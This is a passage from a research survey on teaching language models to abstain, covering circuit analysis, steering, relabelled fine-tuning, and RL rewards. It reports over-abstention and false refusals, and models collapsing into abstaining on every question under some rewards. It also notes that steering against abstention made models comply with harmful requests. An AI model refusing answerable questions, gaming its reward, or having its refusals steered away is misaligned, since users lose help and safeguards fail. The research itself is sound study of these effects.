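To find out why such information has so little influence, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model writes its first token. At that point the model has given each token $t$ in its vocabulary a score $z_t$, called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Nguyen and colleagues put tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" in a set $\mathcal{A}$ and all others in a set $\mathcal{C}$. For an input $x$, they define the margin as the strongest answering token's logit minus the strongest abstaining token's logit:

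$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) \;-\; \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the strongest answering token was about 26 times as probable as the strongest abstaining one.

The components of a model add their outputs to a running total, so the margin splits into a sum:

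$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_{k} v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ collects a few terms that belong to no component. Each component is either an attention head or an MLP, which processes each token separately. A positive $v_k$ pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

A component can make a large contribution without helping to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore gave every component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They trained only the gates, first to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the gates twice more from the resulting values, once pushing them toward 1 (open) and once toward 0 (closed).

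Gates on unimportant components moved in the direction of the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues classed a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. They call these two groups of components together the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

The tests covered ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The three benchmarks contained questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. The margin's mean AUROC was 0.81, so an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The circuit made up a median of 5.2% of a model's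 components.

Components that push the model towards answering tended to come earlier in the model. Through roughly the first 80% of the layers, the running total of contributions moved towards answering, even on questions where the model finally abstained. On those questions, the total then dropped sharply. When the model wrongly answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to make the model abstain.

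This is almost the opposite of what happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where abstaining is the default and recognition overrides it. The two studies used different models and methods, so both descriptions may be right, and the default may differ between models.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the strength of each group of components by multiplying its outputs. At up to three times normal strength, the commitment-promoting group cut false abstention from 32% to 21% but raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 30% to 42%. The abstention-promoting group lowered that share to 20% but raised false abstention to about 42%. These rates imply a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1 throughout, so only the criterion moved. At extreme strengths, the commitment-promoting group almost eliminated false abstention, but the abstention-promoting group never eliminated answers to unanswerable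 questions.

The idea of an early push and a weak late correction is somewhat too simple, however. Removing the commitment-promoting components mostly turned abstentions into answers, when it should have made the models abstain more. The AUROC also fell by 0.17, so these components evidently carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question. Removing the abstention-promoting components also produced more answers but hardly changed the AUROC.

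Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small add-on classifier to decide whether to abstain based on the contributions of the circuit's components. It was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two benchmarks it had not been trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points.

Most of the 12.2 points came from answering more of the answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions that still got an answer fell only from about 30% to 25%, assuming half the test questions were unanswerable, as the published rates imply. The circuit contains information that the model fails to use, but a classifier trained to find that information still missed a quarter of the unanswerable questions. On many of those, the model may not have detected a problem.

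These results depend on the first token. The sign of the margin matched the model's full reply in 97.6% of cases, so the first token is a good shortcut on these benchmarks. It may work less well for nonsense, because the objection can come a sentence into the reply, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The benchmarks consist of well-formed questions, so the circuit may behave differently on gibberish.

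### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A model could abstain because a question looks difficult or resembles questions on which it learned to abstain, without using an estimate of whether its answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions that they had converted to multiple choice with four options.

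GPT-4o first had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the token probabilities. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, with the advice that "It's better to be safe than sorry." GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or the availability of relevant text. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. When it had to choose, it had correctly answered at least a third of the questions it later declined (a later section covers this loss of correct answers).

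To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. Without steering, it abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical analysis, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model acted on its confidence accounted for 26%.

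This is good evidence that confidence matters. However, the researchers found the steering direction by comparing two sets of questions. In one set, Gemma was far more confident in its best answer than in the option to abstain, and in the other that gap was small. The direction may therefore include a readiness to abstain as well as confidence, which would inflate the effect.

Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. Unlike the small models that Moon tested, GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was overcautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even when the threshold was only about 46%.

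Confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. Just before Gemma answered, its activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model that relies on confidence to decide whether to answer will still give wrong answers when it is confident.

### How post-training changes the use of internal information

Post-training can change how well a model's answers use information it already has. *Represented but misread* compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on two kinds of judgment, one of which was whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't, and post-training lowered the answers' $d'$, a measure of how well they distinguish the two, by a further 0.34 on average. In two models with saved copies from each stage, the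 change arose during supervised training.

The other judgment was whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Every model's activations encoded this information almost perfectly, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect it. Post-training fixed the problem for this judgment.

A small amount of training can also connect an answer to the wrong information. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved a model's judgments of authorship for newspaper and textbook passages, but made it tend toward the wrong answer for chat messages. None of these tasks involved abstention, so they are only indirect evidence about what happens when developers train a model to say "I don't know".

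Sometimes a model answers wrongly only because its cutoff between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that preferred "yes" more strongly for valid items than for invalid ones, but preferred it so strongly for both that it always answered "yes". Moving the cutoff alone raised its performance to 81%. This would not have worked for the German texts, because the models often gave human texts a higher likelihood of being AI-written than they gave AI texts.

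### Steering a model towards abstention

Researchers can also steer abstention. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used pairs of questions that differed in one detail. In one pair, the questions are who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. In another, both questions are about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one includes the year that shows which version the user means.

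They used these pairs to calculate one direction for fictional things and another for ambiguous questions. Steering the middle layers of Qwen3-4B along either direction could raise or lower abstention. But steering also raised abstention on answerable questions, and each direction affected abstention on the other kind of question.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, extracted a single direction shared by questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises, and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Steering along it made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% for a random direction. Steering the opposite way removed most abstentions on unanswerable questions, but also made the models comply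 with many harmful requests they would normally refuse.

Some of the extra abstentions contained false statements. One question was who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but the steered Llama replied that there was no record of any such person. Gemma answered that it was a trick question and that neither man had children.

Steering made the models abstain even in small talk, where abstention makes no sense. On 50 conversational openers, Lim and colleagues found that it raised the abstention rate from 8–14% to 64–90%. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with steering it replied that there was no earlier conversation or context. The direction may therefore control a general tendency to withhold a reply, whether or not anything is wrong with the question.

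## Teaching "I don't know" with labelled examples

Developers can teach a model to abstain by training it on examples in which the right response is "I don't know". This works only if the examples include questions that this particular model can't answer. Even then, the trained model usually abstains on many questions it would have answered correctly, as well as on those it would have got wrong, and part of its apparent skill at recognising what it doesn't know is a general tendency to abstain more often.

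### The blind guess

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a fine-tuned model given an unfamiliar input defaults to the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar inputs in its fine-tuning data.

Suppose a training example asks when an obscure village was founded, and the answer is 1247. If the pretraining data included this fact, the example strengthens an existing link between the village and the date. If it didn't, nothing in the question favours 1247 over 1312. The model can still reduce its loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise, by learning to answer such questions with a year.

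Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i),$$

where $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the response wanted for question $x_i$, and $L$ is the loss. The guess $P$ is a single distribution over responses that ignores the question.

In supervised training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the wanted response. A model that can't tell which answer is correct therefore minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies of the answers in the training data. If the answer to half of the unfamiliar multiple-choice questions is B and to the other half C, giving B and C 50% each results in a loss of 0.69 per question, compared with 1.39 for giving all four letters 25% each. If every unfamiliar question is labelled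 "I don't know", the model can reduce its loss on these questions to zero by giving that response a probability of 100%.

Kang and colleagues tested the B-and-C case on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. On familiar questions, the model favoured the right letter. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, even when the answer was A or D. A second model's unfamiliar training examples had answers spread over all four letters, and its predictions moved towards an even split among the four.

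They then used TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. They asked the pretrained model each training question 12 times and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. Three copies of the model received the same questions with different labels.

| Labels in training | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers everywhere | More and more wrong answers |
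| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions only | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

The copy trained on random labels saw just as many examples of abstaining, but it only learned to abstain more often, not when to do so. To teach a model when to abstain, the labels have to correlate with something it can detect, such as the internal signals for unknown names described in the previous section.

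Blind guessing would also explain why supervised training made Tülu 3 more likely to invent sources. If an example answer cites an article the model has never come across, the model can learn only that such answers include a citation.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the theory describes questions about which the model knows nothing, while many real questions are partly familiar. They also drew their test questions from the same datasets as the training questions, so the tests couldn't show how the model responds to questions unlike any in the training data.

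### The same effect with rewards

Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which uses rewards in place of labels. On MMLU, the model could choose one of the four answers or a fifth option to abstain. It gained 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. For abstaining, it lost 3 points in one version and none in the other.

A model that knows nothing about a question has a one-in-four chance of guessing right, so a guess earns on average

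$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-3) = -1.75.$$

That is better than losing 3 points for certain, but worse than losing none. As questions became less familiar, the model trained under the first rule guessed more and the one trained under the second abstained more. The same happened on TriviaQA, where a blind guess is rarely right but still can't do worse than a certain loss of 3 points. (When abstaining costs nothing, these rewards make an answer worthwhile above 60% confidence; the next section gives the general rule.)

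Before the reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues trained the models to abstain on 40% to 50% of questions regardless of content. The models therefore produced abstentions that could be scored from the start.

For longer texts, a developer often can't check every claim, and instead trains a second model, a reward model, to score them. Reward models also guessed blindly. They rated unfamiliar statements as true if the unfamiliar statements in their training data were all true, and as false if those were all false. Kang and colleagues argue that rating false claims as true does more damage, because the model being trained is then rewarded for inventing things.

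To fix this, they trained the reward model on texts written by Llama 2 7B, the model it was built from. Llama mostly gets unfamiliar subjects wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to claims it couldn't judge. For comparison, they trained another reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, which could state many facts that Llama couldn't. The table shows the share of claims in the final models' texts that were true.

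| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47% | 45% |
| Rewards, GPT-3.5 texts | 53% | 54% |
| Rewards, Llama's own texts | 64% | 80% |

These models improved by claiming less, without having to say "I don't know". When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. This was a much smaller error, since *Sam and Friends* was a television show.

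### Relabelling the training data

The TriviaQA experiment leads to a simple recipe:

1. Collect questions with known answers.
2. Ask the model you intend to train each question one or more times.
3. If it answers correctly often enough, keep the true answer as the label.
4. If it doesn't, change the label to "I don't know".
5. Train the model on both groups together.

The best-known version is R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested on LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Their main variant kept the true answer in every example and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. Another variant replaced the answer with one of 16 expressions of uncertainty when the model had got the question wrong.

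Some of those expressions were badly chosen, because they taught the model to say that a question had no knowable answer when the model just didn't know it. For example, when asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know. "I don't know" would have been true, but the answer is known to be Paris.

Researchers also differ in what they count as known. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used a far more lenient test of knowledge when they rebuilt R-Tuning to compare it with their own reinforcement learning method.

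| Version | Attempts per question | "I don't know" label if |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | The answer is wrong |
| Kang and colleagues | 12 | More than 6 answers are wrong |
| Wei and colleagues | 256 | No answer is right |

A single attempt is a noisy test, because a question that the model gets right 70% of the time has a 30% chance of receiving the label "I don't know". With 256 attempts, a question that the model gets right only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of keeping its true answer, which teaches the model to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong.

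Zhang and colleagues also tried a variant that sorts questions without needing known answers. They asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most disagreement among answers as unsure. This variant usually did better than the original on their measure of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its weakness is that a model looks certain when it makes the same mistake ten times.

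### Why the labels go out of date

The labels record which questions one model could answer when the labels were made. If a developer reuses them for a model that can answer more, some of the "I don't know" labels will train it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Reusing them for a model that can answer fewer will train it to guess, because some of the labelled answers will be facts it hasn't learned.

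The same mismatch can develop during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on questions it had answered badly. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer rose for 69% of these. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy rose on only 12% to 23% of them, depending on how long the model was trained. Ordinary relabelling would still mark all of these questions "I don't know", and so train the model to abstain on some questions it was learning to answer.

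Another problem is that the model can represent two questions almost identically, yet they receive opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Zhu and colleagues found many such pairs and suggest that they lead the model to abstain on both questions.

Their method, CRaFT, therefore leaves out questions on which the model was wrong but improving. From the remaining questions, it keeps the right answers that the model gives most consistently and the wrong ones it gives least consistently. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

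| Training | MMLU right | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to reduce false abstention, but it left fewer right answers than plain relabelling on both datasets. It cut wrong answers by even more, so the researchers' combined score improved. If we assume training only turned answers into abstentions, sensitivity ($d'$) rose from about 1.3 to 1.4 on MMLU and from 0.7 to 0.8 on TriviaQA. Most of the difference on MMLU came from the model abstaining more readily. Cleaner labels seem to help only a little.

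### The cost in right answers

The figures that Zhang and colleagues emphasised make R-Tuning seem to have almost no drawbacks, because they cover only the questions the model answered. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the variant that replaced answers was right on 86% of the questions LLaMA 7B answered, compared with 64% after ordinary training. But it answered only 44% of the questions, so it was right on 38% of all of them, compared with 64% after ordinary training.

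Wei and colleagues measured R-Tuning on newer models and counted every question. The models had no documents to consult, and the figures are averages over four benchmarks. The share of questions left unanswered is calculated from the other two columns.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, true answers everywhere | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
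| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, true answers everywhere | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |

The rows for true answers confirm what Kang and colleagues saw in Llama 2. Training only on correct answers stopped both models from abstaining and made them give wrong answers more often.

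R-Tuning did reverse this. Qwen gave 82% fewer wrong answers, but also 57% fewer right ones. That is better than abstaining at random, which would have removed equal shares of both, but the loss of right answers is still large. Llama gave 37% fewer wrong answers and 38% fewer right ones, which is no better than random. Some of the right answers Llama lost may have become wrong ones, since training on true answers alone also reduced its accuracy.

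With retrieved documents to read, Qwen's right answers fell only from 38.6% to 37.7%, while its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to 35.6%. A document may give a model clearer evidence of whether it has the answer than its own memory does.

The loss of right answers is much larger when the questions differ from those in training. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3 8B using only ParaRel questions. If we count "unsure" replies as abstentions, the share of right answers on ParaRel fell from 48.8% to 40.5%. It fell from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

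These results complicate the blind-guess theory. Llama had known the answers to most of the TriviaQA questions, but those questions differed in style and subject from the ones in ParaRel. A model may default to "I don't know" when the type of question is unfamiliar, not only when it lacks the fact. Kang and colleagues couldn't have seen this because they trained and tested on the same kinds of question.

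### Contrast examples

One way to limit false abstention is to add contrast examples, which are questions that resemble those calling for abstention but have good answers. If every training question about a recent event is labelled "I don't know", the model may learn to abstain whenever a question contains a date. Adding similar questions about earlier events, with their answers, makes that shortcut fail during training.

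*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) included such examples in CoCoNot, the collection that supplied part of Tülu 3's training data. CoCoNot has about 10,000 training requests that a model should decline and about 1,000 contrast examples. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added them to the chat training of Llama 3 8B and measured how often the model declined.

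| Training data | Incomplete requests | Questions with no definite answer | Contrast requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 38% | 39% | 1% |
| Chat and requests to decline | 92% | 78% | 32% |
| The same, with contrast examples | 87% | 80% | 18% |

Contrast examples cut mistaken refusals from 32% to 18%, even though there was only one for every ten requests the model should decline. The model correctly abstained on somewhat fewer incomplete requests and on a few more questions with no definite answer. For questions with no definite answer, $d'$ rose from about 1.2 to 1.8, so the model got better at recognizing them. These figures are rough because some of the contrast requests resemble harmful ones, and declining those would be a mistaken safety refusal.

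Jain and colleagues also trained the model to begin each reply with a marker for either declining or answering, which further reduced mistaken refusals to 13%. A developer can then change how probable the declining marker must be before the model uses it, without retraining. Lowering that cutoff to 10% made the model decline more requests of nearly every kind, but mistaken refusals rose to 23%.

In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline about 2,000 questions about events after its training data ended. The model also declined about 15% of ordinary TriviaQA questions, up from almost none, and about 50% of the other kinds of request in CoCoNot, up from 40%. Abstention began to spread to other questions with as few as 200 examples. The increase was at least as large on questions the model should have answered as on those it should have declined, so the training had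 mostly made the model more likely to decline requests in general.

When they added an equal number of contrast examples about earlier events, neither rate rose, so the contrast examples had prevented both the harmful and the useful spread. A developer who relies on contrast examples may therefore need examples of every kind of input that calls for abstention. This is consistent with the Tülu 3 results, since Kirichenko and colleagues attributed that model's weakness on missing context to a shortage of such examples.

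### Does abstention carry over to nonsense?

Obscure facts are easy to collect and relabel, so it would be convenient if a model that learned to abstain on them also flagged invented terms and false premises.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions about invented things, such as how long an animal called the Leogoteo lives, and questions with false premises, such as why mice can catch cats. After R-Tuning with replaced answers, LLaMA 7B declined 99.5% of the questions about invented things and 97.7% of those with false premises. After ordinary training, it declined about 20% of each, although the prompt allowed it to decline.

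These tests contained no answerable questions, so they can't show whether a model recognizes nonsense or just declines most questions. The same variant of R-Tuning also made LLaMA 7B decline 72% of real ParaRel questions on subjects outside its training. It answered about 20% of those questions correctly, compared with 34% for the pretrained model. Its near-perfect scores on nonsense therefore partly reflect a tendency to decline most unfamiliar-looking questions. The gap between 72% and 99.5% suggests that it also recognized something about the invented terms, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

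The clearest recent evidence of transfer concerns missing information. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 reasoning models on a single problem about the cost of a payphone call, with the initial price per minute left out. They gave a frozen copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. Then, without labels, they trained the model to match the copy's token probabilities on the model's own attempts at the problem, which it made without seeing the instruction. Training took ten updates, each based on 32 attempts.

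They tested the result on 744 problems in mathematics, history and science. These are the figures for the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Correctly abstained | Correctly answered | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
| Trained on it with the price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% | 0.0% |

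Restoring the missing price removed the benefit, so extra practice alone did not explain it. Five short examples with missing information but no mathematics also worked, raising correct abstention to 77% on average. Two intricate puzzles on which the instructed copy hesitated produced almost no gain, so the choice of example mattered. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved less from the training than from the instruction.

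One example could have this much effect because the model already had most of the ability. Before training, when Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that a premise was missing, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu found that training cut such cases almost tenfold, while the information in the activations about missing premises stayed the same. Compared with the instruction, training seems mainly to have lowered the criterion for abstaining. The rates in the table imply a $d'$ of about 2.9 after training and 3.2 with the instruction, but this difference depends on about ten false abstentions.

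However, this transfer was between subjects, not kinds of input, because the history and science questions also lacked information needed to answer them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on obscure facts and then tested it on invented terms mixed with equally odd real ones.

Evidence from inside models gives reason to expect some transfer between kinds of input. Itai and colleagues found that the directions for ambiguous questions, fictional things and harmful requests partly overlap, so training on one kind could easily affect the others. But this overlap could spread general caution just as easily as the ability to recognize such inputs. Invented names are the most promising case because models already respond to them much as they do to rare real names.

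False premises made of familiar parts are a harder case. A model's confidence in its answer helps it detect gaps in its knowledge, but Wagner found that it is a weak indicator of whether a premise is false. A model could therefore learn to abstain from questions about every obscure village and still explain the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution as if it were a real property.

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether this training carries over to gibberish. Kang and colleagues deliberately left out inputs that look unlike the training examples, and observed that models tend to answer those with nonsense instead of plausible errors. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure facts might also say it about a random string, but the theory of the blind guess doesn't predict that it will.

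## Rewarding abstention with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores the replies a model gives during training, so it doesn't require "I don't know" labels, which describe what the model knew before training started. Developers can score abstaining higher than a wrong answer. In several experiments, this cut wrong answers by more than half while modestly reducing right ones. In others, the model ended up abstaining on every question, and its average reward could keep rising while this happened.

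### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model with probability $q$ of being right earns on average

$$q - (1-q)L = (1+L)\,q - L$$

points by answering. This beats abstaining exactly when

$$q > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The threshold is 50% for $L = 1$, about 82% for $L = 4.5$ and 90% for $L = 9$. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for benchmarks is the same, except that it starts with a threshold and calculates the penalty from it.

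Developers can also change the reward for abstaining. If this reward is $r$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(L+r)/(1+L)$, so with $L = 1$, a reward of 0.3 raises the threshold from 50% to 65%. Only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, so Kang and colleagues' rewards of 2 and −3 points are equivalent to $L = 1.5$.

### How TruthRL works

TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses $L = 1$. Training repeats these steps:

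1. The model writes a group of replies to the same question.
2. A second language model compares each reply with the known answer and marks it as right, wrong or an abstention.
3. Each mark becomes a reward $r_i$.
4. The program calculates each reply's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

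5. Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative advantages less likely.

The usual reward for such training is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. If a group consists of one abstention and one made-up answer, both earn −1, which is also the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them. When a group also contains right answers, the reward discourages abstentions and errors equally. Because guesses are sometimes right, guessing earns more on average than abstaining, and training makes abstention rarer. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, abstention soon fell almost to zero.

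With a three-valued reward (+1, 0 and −1), the same abstention earns 0 and the invented answer earns −1. The average is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the invented answer −1, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question. In larger groups, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. For example, a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions has an average of −0.375, so training favours abstaining. If four answers are right and one is wrong, again with three abstentions, the average is +0.375 and training discourages abstaining.

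Wei and colleagues trained models on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The first two groups of rows show averages over all four sets. The last group shows results on CRAG only, where the models were given retrieved documents to read.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
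| Qwen2.5-7B, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama with documents, no extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama with documents, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
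| Llama with documents, three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The paper's main result is that Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. Its right answers also rose, though by less than with the two-valued reward. Without documents, Qwen gave 79% fewer wrong answers but also 18% fewer right ones. R-Tuning did much worse, removing about as many of Qwen's wrong answers but more than half of its right ones.

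We can estimate sensitivity ($d'$) by using the models trained to answer everything as a guide to what each model would have said if it hadn't abstained. On that assumption, $d'$ without documents is about 1.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama after TruthRL, compared with about 1.0 for both after R-Tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the models better at choosing when to abstain, as well as more cautious.

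TruthRL also caused less abstention than R-Tuning on questions the model should answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama abstained 91% of the time with R-Tuning. With TruthRL, it abstained on 3% and got 85% right, slightly more than before training.

Raising the reward for abstaining made Llama abstain more often. On CRAG with documents, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 led it to abstain on 15%, 24% and 34% of the questions and to answer 58%, 57% and 51% correctly. Wei and colleagues also tried a higher reward for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in 256 earlier attempts. This slightly increased wrong answers on CRAG, which they attribute to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

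### Models that abstain on everything

The same reward can work much less well. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Early in training, most of the groups from which the model could learn anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in such a group, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to recall more of what it knew.

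When Gao and colleagues used a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. All the replies in a group then earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. The researchers call this the "abstention trap". With larger batches, the model kept answering some questions, but its accuracy still dropped early in training.

The remedy, KARL, makes the reward depend on the group of replies to each question. If at least one reply is right, right answers earn +1, while errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1. In the first stage of training, half of the questions use a two-valued reward instead, so that groups containing only errors and abstentions have no effect for those questions. The second stage uses the new reward for all questions.

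On NaturalQuestions, Llama answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly after training with KARL, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% with TruthRL's reward, and 38.7% and 55.3% before training. If we again use a model trained with a two-valued reward as the guide, $d'$ is about 0.9 to 1.0 for Llama under both methods, and roughly the same for Qwen. Most of KARL's benefit therefore seems to come from a less cautious criterion. Its reward encourages this by design, because it counts abstaining as an error whenever at least one answer in a group of eight is right. For a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, the chance of that is 83%.

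In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show that a small model's behavior can change suddenly. They trained two models on medical exam questions with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option, setting $L = 1$ and varying the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B abstains | Granite 2B right | Qwen3 4B abstains | Qwen3 4B right |
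|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46% | 6.5% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to be chance. The models' starting accuracy may explain why Granite jumped and Qwen didn't. Granite got 47% right when it had to answer, so always answering would earn it about −0.06 points per question. Once abstaining earned 0, always abstaining was better than always answering. Qwen got 67.5% right, so always answering would earn it 0.35 points per question, slightly more than the highest reward for abstaining.

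On open mathematics questions, by contrast, Granite hardly ever wrote "I don't know" before training (0.03% of replies) and never did after reinforcement learning, although its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%. Training can only strengthen replies that the model produces, and at that initial rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies would contain an abstention to reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-valued reward in KARL's first stage, the model also stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention.

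One way around this is to teach the model to abstain before reinforcement learning, as Kang and colleagues did. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the labels had been replaced with "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, this reduced wrong answers on mathematics questions from 34% to 26%, but also reduced right answers from 66% to 35%, as the model abstained on the remaining 39%. For most purposes, the loss of right answers outweighs the reduction in wrong ones.

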